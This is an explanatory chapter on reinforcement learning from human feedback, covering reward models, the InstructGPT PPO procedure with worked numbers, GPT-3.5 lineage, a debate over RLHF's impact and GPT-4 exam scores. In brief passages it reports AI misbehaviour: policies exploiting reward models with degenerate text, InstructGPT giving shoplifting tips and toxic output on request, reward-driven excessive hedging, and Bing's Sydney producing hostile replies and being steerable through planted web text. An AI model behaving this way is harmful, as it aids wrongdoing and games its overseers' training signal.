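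A reward model receives only the labelers' choices, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from a considered judgement. The policy then learns to produce output that the shortcut favors. Evaluation by the same labelers won't reveal the problem, since they apply the same shortcut when they compare the finished models. Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed their set-up, in which labelers judged new output throughout training. By the time the quality checks identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices.

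### Better judgements of Reddit summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the task with larger models and much more careful labelers. They gave three reasons why a model that learns to make human-written summaries probable may still not write good ones:

- The loss does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms.
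- The model has to make every demonstration probable, including the poor ones.
- Exposure bias, the problem that Ranzato and colleagues named, can make the model's output worse.

The second reason mattered for this dataset because the demonstrations varied in quality. They were the short summaries, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), that Reddit users had added to their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. After all filtering, 123,169 posts remained, about two thirds of them on relationships. They avoided training on news because copying an article's first three sentences worked too well as a summary.

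The researchers started with models in the style of GPT-3 and fine-tuned them on the Reddit summaries with supervised learning. They then collected human comparisons between pairs of summaries and trained a reward model on them with the loss above. Next, they used PPO to train the policy to maximize the predicted score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. They repeated the process with comparisons that included summaries from the new models. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

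The labeling changed the most. Stiennon and colleagues sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the results before training on them. New labelers went through paid training and had to reach a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. They could ask questions in a shared chat room and got regular feedback. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they understood each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. Then they rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

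On one set of summary comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time. The researchers shared a definition of a good summary but agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. The reward model was fairly robust to this noise. Removing the least confident choices from its training data made it less accurate, and removing choices by the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

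To evaluate the models, labelers compared their summaries with those written by Reddit users. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion weights 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. Both models had learned to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, but only the smaller one had then been trained on feedback. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion weights did even better. Labelers gave 45 per cent of its summaries the top score of 7 out of 7, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent for the Reddit users.

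Part of this improvement came from length. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries within the limit, and longer summaries can include more of the post. To estimate preferences at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the lengths. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and supervised models at 6.7 billion weights. The adjustment also lowered the rate at which labelers preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' by about 5 points, to around 65 per cent. Most of the gain remained, but the headline figures overstate it for readers who want the shortest possible summary.

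They also tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles, without any further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion weights | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion weights | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion weights | 300 | 5.40 |
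| Human-written summary | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback-trained model came close to the model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. This suggests that it had learned something about summarising in general, beyond the habits of Reddit users. The first three sentences of the article still received the highest rating in the table. The researchers investigated and found that many of the human-written news summaries left out a key point or added information not in the article, so the labelers' judgements were mostly reasonable this time.

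The learned score was also better than ROUGE at detecting changes of meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97 per cent of the time. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57 per cent of pairs from the supervised models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on pairs from the feedback-trained model. The reward model agreed with labelers on 62 per cent of these harder pairs. However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the improved version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred that version about three quarters of the time.

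The experiment can't show that judgements are a better use of people's time than demonstrations. Trained labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written. In a fair test, the same labelers would have spent the same time writing excellent summaries for supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a test would have been too expensive.

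The result also doesn't show that the gain depended on reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-N as well, in which the supervised model writes many summaries of a post and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted score. They report, without giving the figures, that labelers found these summaries about as good as those of the PPO-trained models when the average predicted score was the same. Best-of-N needs no further training of the language model, but picking the best of 64 summaries requires generating 64 for every post. Reinforcement learning moves the extra computation into training, which took about 320 GPU-days for the larger model, and the trained model then needs to generate only one summary per post.

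## The InstructGPT procedure, step by step (2022)

The summarisation experiments covered a single task, and the researchers could give labelers one definition of a good summary. InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, so Ouyang and colleagues used the same method with different data. One prompt in their dataset defines serendipity as a happy chance event and adds, "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 continued it with three more definitions, each followed by the same request. The rest of this section follows that prompt from the labelers to the update of the model's weights.

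### Where the prompts came from

Users of the original GPT-3 seldom gave it plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several solved examples, and some were based on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. The researchers used these prompts to train a first InstructGPT model, which learned only from demonstrations and entered beta testing in early 2021. Its users then supplied most of the later prompts through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed.

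The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. More than 96 per cent of the prompts were in English. In the reward model's dataset, 46 per cent of the prompts were requests to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12 per cent were open questions, and 4 per cent were requests for a summary.

| Training prompts for | From labelers | From customers | Total | What people added |
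|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT total includes some instructions more than once, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by attaching different solved examples to it. PPO needs no human labels because the reward model supplies the scores. The PPO prompts all came from customers, so they can't have included the serendipity prompt, which a labeler wrote. For this walk-through, we'll suppose a customer typed it too.

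### Who judged the answers, and by what standard

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to do the labeling. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own flags and rankings. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American.

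For the serendipity prompt, a labeler wrote this demonstration: "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." SFT trained the model to make such sentences probable.

To collect rankings, the researchers showed a labeler between four and nine answers to one prompt, most of them from SFT models. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for questions such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. The labeler then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. All of these judgements applied to whole answers, and the researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings.

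Labelers looked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer does what the user meant, clearly and without rambling. These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, since they said those were what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labelers applied to the finished models. When someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gives tips, which the researchers attribute to prioritizing helpfulness in the training data.

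Labelers agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers in the summarisation project had. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. To save money, most comparisons went to only one labeler, so the dataset rarely shows where people would have disagreed.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked how much the reward model depended on particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4 per cent of the time and the choices of the fifth group 69.6 per cent. A reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

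### One ranking, up to 36 comparisons

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The loss for one prompt is the pairwise loss from the earlier work, averaged over its pairs:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Because of the averaging, a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. Suppose a labeler ranks four invented answers to the serendipity prompt, and the half-trained reward model scores the second-best answer above the best. The last column shows how far one step of size 1 would move each score if training could move the scores directly.

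| Rank | Answer | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It was serendipity that I missed my train and met Ana. | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| 2 | Serendipity is a nice word. | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| 3 | Serendipity means a happy accident. | 0.0 | −0.06 |
| 4 | Use the word in a paragraph. | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The second answer is in three pairs. Losing to the first answer pushes its score down more than beating the other two pushes it up, so its score falls slightly. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.40.

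Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. Each answer from a set of nine appeared in eight pairs, and each pair could lead to a separate update. After one pass through the data, the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had fitted the training answers too closely to judge new ones well. The researchers solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch element, so that each answer contributed to only one update. This also saved computation, because the network processed each of the nine answers once instead of processing 72 answers in 36 separate pairs.

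The reward model trained on the dataset only once, because further passes quickly led to overfitting. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, excluding ties.

The reward model has 6 billion weights and, like the earlier one built from GPT-2, a final layer that outputs a single number. The main text of the InstructGPT paper says that training started from the SFT model. According to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets. This choice was mostly for historical reasons, and other starting points gave similar results. Ouyang and colleagues used the same reward model for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion weights. A reward model with 175 billion weights could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute.

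Before PPO, the researchers shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

### The objective

The policy started as an SFT model, though not the one that Ouyang and colleagues used as a baseline in their evaluations. The baseline went through the demonstrations 16 times. The starting model for PPO went through them twice, with 10 per cent pretraining data mixed in. A frozen copy of this starting model served as the reference for the KL penalty. Write p for the policy, p_SFT for the frozen copy, and z for a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Training maximises

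E[ r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log p(z) ]

The first average is over customer prompts x and the answers y that the policy produces, and the second is over pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

The **reward** term r(x, y) is the reward model's score. It makes the policy favour answers that labelers would probably rank higher, and it is the only part of the objective based on their rankings.

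The second term, the **KL penalty**, compares how probable the answer is under the policy and under the frozen copy. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, so the reward model's scores are most reliable for similar answers. Lambert explains that without a penalty, the policy can learn to produce repetitive or degenerate text that happens to score well.

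Setting β to 0.02 leaves the policy a lot of room to depart from the frozen copy. If an answer has 100 tokens and the policy gives each one 1.65 times the probability that the frozen copy does, the penalty is 100 × 0.02 × log 1.65, or about 1. The change is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the reward model's score by at least that much. A difference of 1 in score corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rate the results of a range of β values. Ratings were poor at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

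**The pretraining term.** The quantity log p(z) is the negative of the next-token loss from pretraining, so part of the third phase is still next-token prediction. Without the pretraining term, PPO made the models worse at some public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a given passage. The researchers call this loss of ability an "alignment tax". Their name for the version that includes the term is PPO-ptx, and this is the version they mean by InstructGPT.

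Strengthening the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy close to an earlier model, worked less well than mixing in pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the model with 1.3 billion weights, using the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even with β at 2, a hundred times the normal value, the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more reversed those losses with a smaller drop in reward. One likely reason is that the KL penalty is computed only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly measure changes in the model's predictions on other kinds of text.

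For every answer the policy produced, the program also drew eight pieces of pretraining text. With four pieces per answer, the next-token loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, labelers' ratings seemed to improve further in preliminary experiments, but training took several times longer.

### From one score to four rewards

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For InstructGPT, one round of training goes as follows:

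1. The policy produces answers to a batch of 512 prompts, drawing each token at random.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer once, and the program subtracts the KL penalty at each token.
3. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come at each point in the answer. From these predictions, the program works out an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better things went than expected.
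4. The program splits the batch into eight minibatches of 64 answers and updates the policy and the value function after each one.

The run covered 256,000 answers in 500 rounds. It used about 31,000 different prompts, so each came up about eight times, usually with a new answer.

Suppose the policy answers the serendipity prompt with "Serendipity struck." If each word is one token, the answer has four tokens: the two words, the period and a marker that ends the text. The reward model gives the answer a score of 0.8. The numbers in this example are invented, except for β.

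Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's earlier summarisation work with public code and described where this score comes from. Their reward model computes a number at every token, but the program uses only the one at the end marker. In one summary, the number was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end marker. Nearly all the earlier numbers were negative in this and the other summaries they examined, so those numbers can't be used to score individual tokens. If an answer breaks off without an end marker, PPO does not use its score.

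The KL penalty can be split by token because it is a difference of log-probabilities, which add up over the answer. Each token's reward is the negative of its own penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

| Token | Probability, policy | Probability, frozen copy | KL penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serendipity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.014 | −0.014 |
| struck | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.032 | −0.032 |
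| . | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| End marker | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.001 | 0.801 |

The end marker receives a small bonus because the policy now gives it a lower probability than the frozen copy does. The four rewards add up to 0.755. Almost all of that total is given at the last token, although the choice of "struck" may have mattered much more than the choice of the last token.

### The value function and the advantage

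The value function starts as a copy of the 6-billion-weight reward model, but it is trained to predict the total reward from an unfinished answer. Suppose it predicts 0.20 before the first token. After "Serendipity" its prediction drops to 0.10, because many answers that begin that way go on to give a definition. After "struck" it rises to 0.60, because the answer now looks like a real sentence.

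For each token, the program computes how much the outlook improved:

δₜ = rₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

Here rₜ is the token's reward and V is the prediction. The advantage combines a token's own δ with the later ones, which count for less the further away they are:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

The table uses λ = 0.95, which Lambert gives as a typical setting for language models.

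| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serendipity | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.114 | 0.51 |
| struck | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.468 | 0.65 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| End marker | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.101 | 0.10 |

The prediction after the end marker is 0 because no more reward can follow. "Struck" gets the largest advantage because the predicted reward rose most when it appeared. "Serendipity" has a negative δ but a positive advantage because the answer turned out well.

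λ determines how much the advantage depends on the value function's later predictions. With λ = 0, the advantage of each token would be its δ alone, and training would make "Serendipity" less likely only because the value function made its prediction as if a definition would follow. With λ = 1, the token's advantage would be 0.755 − 0.20, or 0.555, the difference between the reward that followed and the prediction. That figure doesn't depend on the later predictions, but it varies more from one sampled answer to the next.

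The policy gradient then weights each token by its own advantage instead of by the score of the whole answer. The next table shows one step of size 0.1, as if training could change the logits directly and each position had only one alternative token. The last column repeats the calculation with a score of 0 and everything else the same.

| Token | Probability before | After, if the score is 0.8 | After, if the score is 0 |
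|---|---|---|---|
| Serendipity | 0.400 | 0.415 | 0.395 |
| struck | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| . | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.486 |
| End marker | 0.9000 | 0.9002 | 0.8987 |

With the lower score, the advantages are −0.18, −0.07, −0.56 and −0.70, so all four increases become decreases. The full stop and the end marker get the largest penalties because the value function still predicted a good score when it reached them. That prediction may have been wrong after "struck", in which case the largest penalties fall on the wrong tokens.

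The value function learns from the same answers by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that followed. With a score of 0.8, its first prediction moves up from 0.20 towards 0.755. If similar answers keep scoring well, the predictions rise to match the rewards and the advantages shrink towards zero. The value function is therefore a baseline that adjusts to the prompt and the text so far.

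### The clipped update

The policy gradient is only valid for answers that the current policy produced. After one update the policy has changed, and the batch is slightly out of date. To correct for this, PPO uses the ratio ρ, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy produced the answer. It then maximises the average over all tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

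where clip holds the ratio within the given limits. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. "Struck" had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, so the objective stops rising once its probability reaches 0.12. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient stops once the probability has fallen by a fifth.

The clip removes the incentive to go further but doesn't block an overshoot. If the program took a second step of the same size on this answer, the probability of "struck" would rise from 0.111 to about 0.125, and only a third step would leave it unchanged. The clip also allows corrections. If updates on other answers had pushed "struck" down to 0.07, the minimum in the formula would select the unclipped term, and the gradient would still push the probability back up.

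Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39 without any limit on the updates, mainly because of a very low score on one task. These experiments used tiny networks and reused each batch several times, which gave the policy many chances to move too far.

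InstructGPT used each answer in only one update. The ratio was exactly 1 for the first minibatch, and for each of the other seven it differed from 1 only because of the updates made on the minibatches before it. The clip therefore probably had much less effect than in the robotics tests. It also did not guarantee stability. Runs without the pretraining term broke down at every learning rate above about 0.000008.

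Huang and colleagues recommend turning off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a slightly different probability each time the program computes it, so the ratio differs from 1 even before any update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. The clip compares the policy with the version that produced the current batch, which changes every round, so small permitted steps could add up to a very large change over 500 rounds. The KL penalty also penalizes this accumulated drift because it always compares the policy with the same frozen copy.

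PPO needs four networks in memory: the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and the value function. For the largest InstructGPT model, the first two had 175 billion weights each. Training that model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. SFT had taken 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640.

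## What the third phase changed in InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2022 to 2023)

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) 73.4 per cent of the time, plus or minus 2 points. Ouyang and colleagues built both models from GPT-3 with 175 billion weights and trained both on their labelers' demonstrations. This comparison is the closest OpenAI came to measuring what RLHF adds to SFT in a general-purpose model. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the evidence on those models is more indirect.

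### InstructGPT against the supervised model

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts the researchers had kept out of the training data. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle. GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen opening before each prompt, then the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO did best. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for an opening that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

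| Model compared with InstructGPT (all with 175 billion weights) | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the chosen opening | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

The 85 per cent figure reflects the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. Labelers also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model had been through both phases, so this result is evidence for fine-tuning as a whole.

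In the table, InstructGPT beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat GPT-3 with the chosen opening, which would suggest that training on 13,000 demonstrations helped no more than writing a good prompt. Yet the SFT model ranked above GPT-3 with the opening when labelers compared the models against the SFT baseline. The margins of error (2 points and 4 points) overlap, so the two results may not conflict, but they are a reason not to read the percentages as exact distances between models.

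FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and the resulting models did slightly worse than the SFT model. The researchers attributed this to the collections' emphasis on tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The choice of training examples therefore has a considerable effect on a model's performance, even before reinforcement learning starts.

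RLHF also used more data than SFT (rankings for 33,000 prompts and a further 31,000 prompts for PPO, against 13,000 demonstrations) and about twelve times as much computing. The 73.4 per cent reflects the gain from all of this together. For a comparison of equal effort, Ouyang and colleagues could have had labelers spend the same additional hours writing more demonstrations for SFT, or trained the SFT model to imitate the answers that labelers ranked first. They tried neither. However, their SFT model was not a weak baseline, because they chose the final version by its reward-model score, so the rankings had already had some influence on it.

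The separate group of labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, where a model trained to follow instructions has less of an advantage.

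### Invention, toxicity and hedging

Labelers marked specific faults as well as their overall preference. Compared with GPT-3, the PPO models more often followed explicit constraints ("Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less") and more often attempted the right task. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. This comparison is also with GPT-3, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF, because a model trained only on demonstrations may also make up less than GPT-3.

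To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the SFT model and two others, each with 175 billion weights, continue 1,729 prompts, many of them chosen because they tend to provoke offensive text. The SFT model was the least toxic. Labelers also liked its continuations least and thought they followed least well from the prompts, so it may have been less toxic only because it wrote very short or broken text.

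InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, which fits its training, since labelers put helpfulness first. On two tests of social bias, it did no better than GPT-3.

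Some faults probably came from the labelers' judgements. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 replied that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed the unknown factors, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which the reward model then learned to score highly. Each of the unknown factors is reasonable to mention, but so much hedging makes the answer as a whole a poor one.

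InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that were rare in its fine-tuning data. When asked in French for a story about a frog, it wrote one, whereas GPT-3 had responded with more story assignments. It also explained a list in a computer program, though not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeds at such requests, and they note that it often replies in English to requests in other languages.

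### The losses on public benchmarks

The alignment tax went beyond SQuAD and DROP. PPO without the pretraining term also made the model worse than GPT-3 at choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. Adding the term reduced the declines on all four tests, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained below it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. The term had little effect on labelers' preferences, although the larger models trained with it did slightly worse on prompts written for GPT-3.

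Ouyang and colleagues cared about these losses partly because, if fine-tuning made a model noticeably less capable, developers with demanding tasks would have a reason to use the version without it. They judged the remaining losses to be small. Readers who need a model for translation might disagree, but the tests mostly cover tasks that few of OpenAI's customers were asking for.

### Which GPT-3.5 models had reinforcement learning

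In 2022, OpenAI's API offered several models under the name InstructGPT, most of them trained without PPO. The InstructGPT paper uses that name for models trained with PPO, so the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI explained the difference in a model index for researchers, a web page it later took down. Commenters on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) used the index as one of their main pieces of evidence for which models had been trained with PPO.

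| Model | Built on | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | SFT on written demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 base model | SFT on demonstrations and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-003 | Improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a ChatGPT model | Improvement on text-davinci-003 | RLHF, adapted to chat |

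The index describes ChatGPT only as a model descended from text-davinci-003 and adapted for chat, without mentioning RLHF. OpenAI supplies that detail in its account of GPT-4, where it writes that it used RLHF as it had with its prior GPT models.

OpenAI called the method behind text-davinci-002 FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Labelers rated answers from OpenAI's various models on a scale from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained the new model to imitate only the answers rated 7, using the ordinary next-token loss. If a labeler gave "Serendipity struck." a 7 and "Serendipity is a nice word." a 3, OpenAI trained on the first and discarded the second. Training could make the discarded answer less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability of other answers.

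FeedME uses people's judgements of whole answers, but no reward model or PPO. One commenter under Christiano's post counted this as a type of reinforcement learning if a developer repeats it on the model's own answers, since it moves the model towards answers with high scores. Another objected that it involves no credit assignment over time. FeedME resembles the policy-gradient method REINFORCE with a score of 1 for the best answers, 0 for the rest and no baseline. The match is inexact because REINFORCE needs answers from the current model, and OpenAI collected its examples from many models. Some of those models may have been trained with PPO, in which case text-davinci-002 learned indirectly from reinforcement learning.

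Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 may not isolate the effect of PPO. According to the index, models with the same training method may have had different data, and commenters noted that the base model of text-davinci-003 might also have changed. OpenAI never published a paper on GPT-3.5 and did not disclose how many demonstrations and comparisons it used, its PPO settings, or scores for one GPT-3.5 model immediately before and after PPO. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in January 2024 and scheduled the standard gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 models for withdrawal from its developer interface on 23 October 2026.

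### Did RLHF make ChatGPT a success?

Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, worked at OpenAI until the start of 2021. He wrote his post about two months after ChatGPT appeared, to answer people in AI safety who thought RLHF research had done harm by making AI systems more useful and profitable, and so bringing dangerous capabilities closer. He replied, among other things, that RLHF did not matter much commercially. "Imitation learning works nearly as well," he wrote, and if his group had not developed RLHF, others would have once it was worth money.

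Christiano's main critic in the comments found this baffling. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as a $10 billion investment. The first claim is wrong, because ChatGPT also had a newer base model, trained on code as well as text, and its predecessors had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated answers. Christiano similarly said that capabilities had increased significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

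He attributed ChatGPT's success instead to OpenAI making it easy to use and training it to talk directly to the public, whereas earlier models were mainly for developers. In his view, people had also not noticed how good language models had become since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 was, and the release showed them what they would soon have noticed anyway. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the model with supervised learning on good dialogues.

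The critic had a better argument about control. With RLHF, a developer can train a model towards almost any target that people can recognise. The critic considered scandalous remarks the biggest problem of earlier chatbots, and thought that preventing them by writing examples would have been much more laborious and less precise. Christiano replied that the biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

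Neither had much data. Christiano had seen direct comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 that suggested "real but modest effects". One commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results. On the day ChatGPT came out, the same commenter found it clearly better at dialogue. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

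The discussion resumed in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The critic cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If that was right, Sydney showed what a chatbot without RLHF would be like, and the critic considered it economically unviable. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, and both had been trained without RLHF. The critic accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney could search the web, so users could steer it by publishing text for it to find. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because outsiders could only guess how it was trained.

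Another commenter suggested that RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but do more to make terrible answers rare. If so, this may explain why the two sides judged the same models so differently. A researcher comparing typical answers would see a small effect, while a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot would see a large one, because hostile users will look for the worst answers and publish them. The commenter called this a fairly uninformed guess, and nobody in the discussion tested it.

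The two sides also had different alternatives to RLHF in mind. Christiano's evidence came from text-davinci-002, which had learned to imitate answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. If PPO improved on that model only modestly, the ratings may already have supplied much of the benefit of RLHF. Written dialogues alone might not have done as well, and InstructGPT's 73.4 per cent win rate against a model trained only on demonstrations suggests a larger gap. Christiano may therefore be right that PPO was dispensable, even if his critic is also right that the model needed human judgements of whole answers.

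They came closer to agreeing on the money. Christiano said he would probably accept the figure of 10 billion dollars after the critic explained that it was a share of the roughly 200 to 500 billion dollars invested in AI each year. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

### GPT-4's exam scores before and after

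OpenAI published scores for both the base and finished versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and parts of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the finished model 74.0 per cent.

| Exam (multiple-choice questions only) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
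| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Thirteen exam scores rose after RLHF and fifteen fell. Some individual scores changed a lot, but the exams are short. On the 60-question chemistry exam, the model went from 35 correct answers to 43, and chance could account for much of that increase. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

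OpenAI designed the test to bring out what each model could do. Every prompt began with several solved problems from a similar exam, each with an explanation and a final letter, so that even a base model would answer in the same format. The scores therefore don't measure how useful either model would be to someone who just types a question. OpenAI left the essay questions out of the comparison because its way of collecting essays probably favours a model that follows instructions.

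Since OpenAI's "RLHF" may include supervised fine-tuning here too, the before-and-after figures are best read as the effect of everything that followed pretraining.

### Truthfulness and calibration

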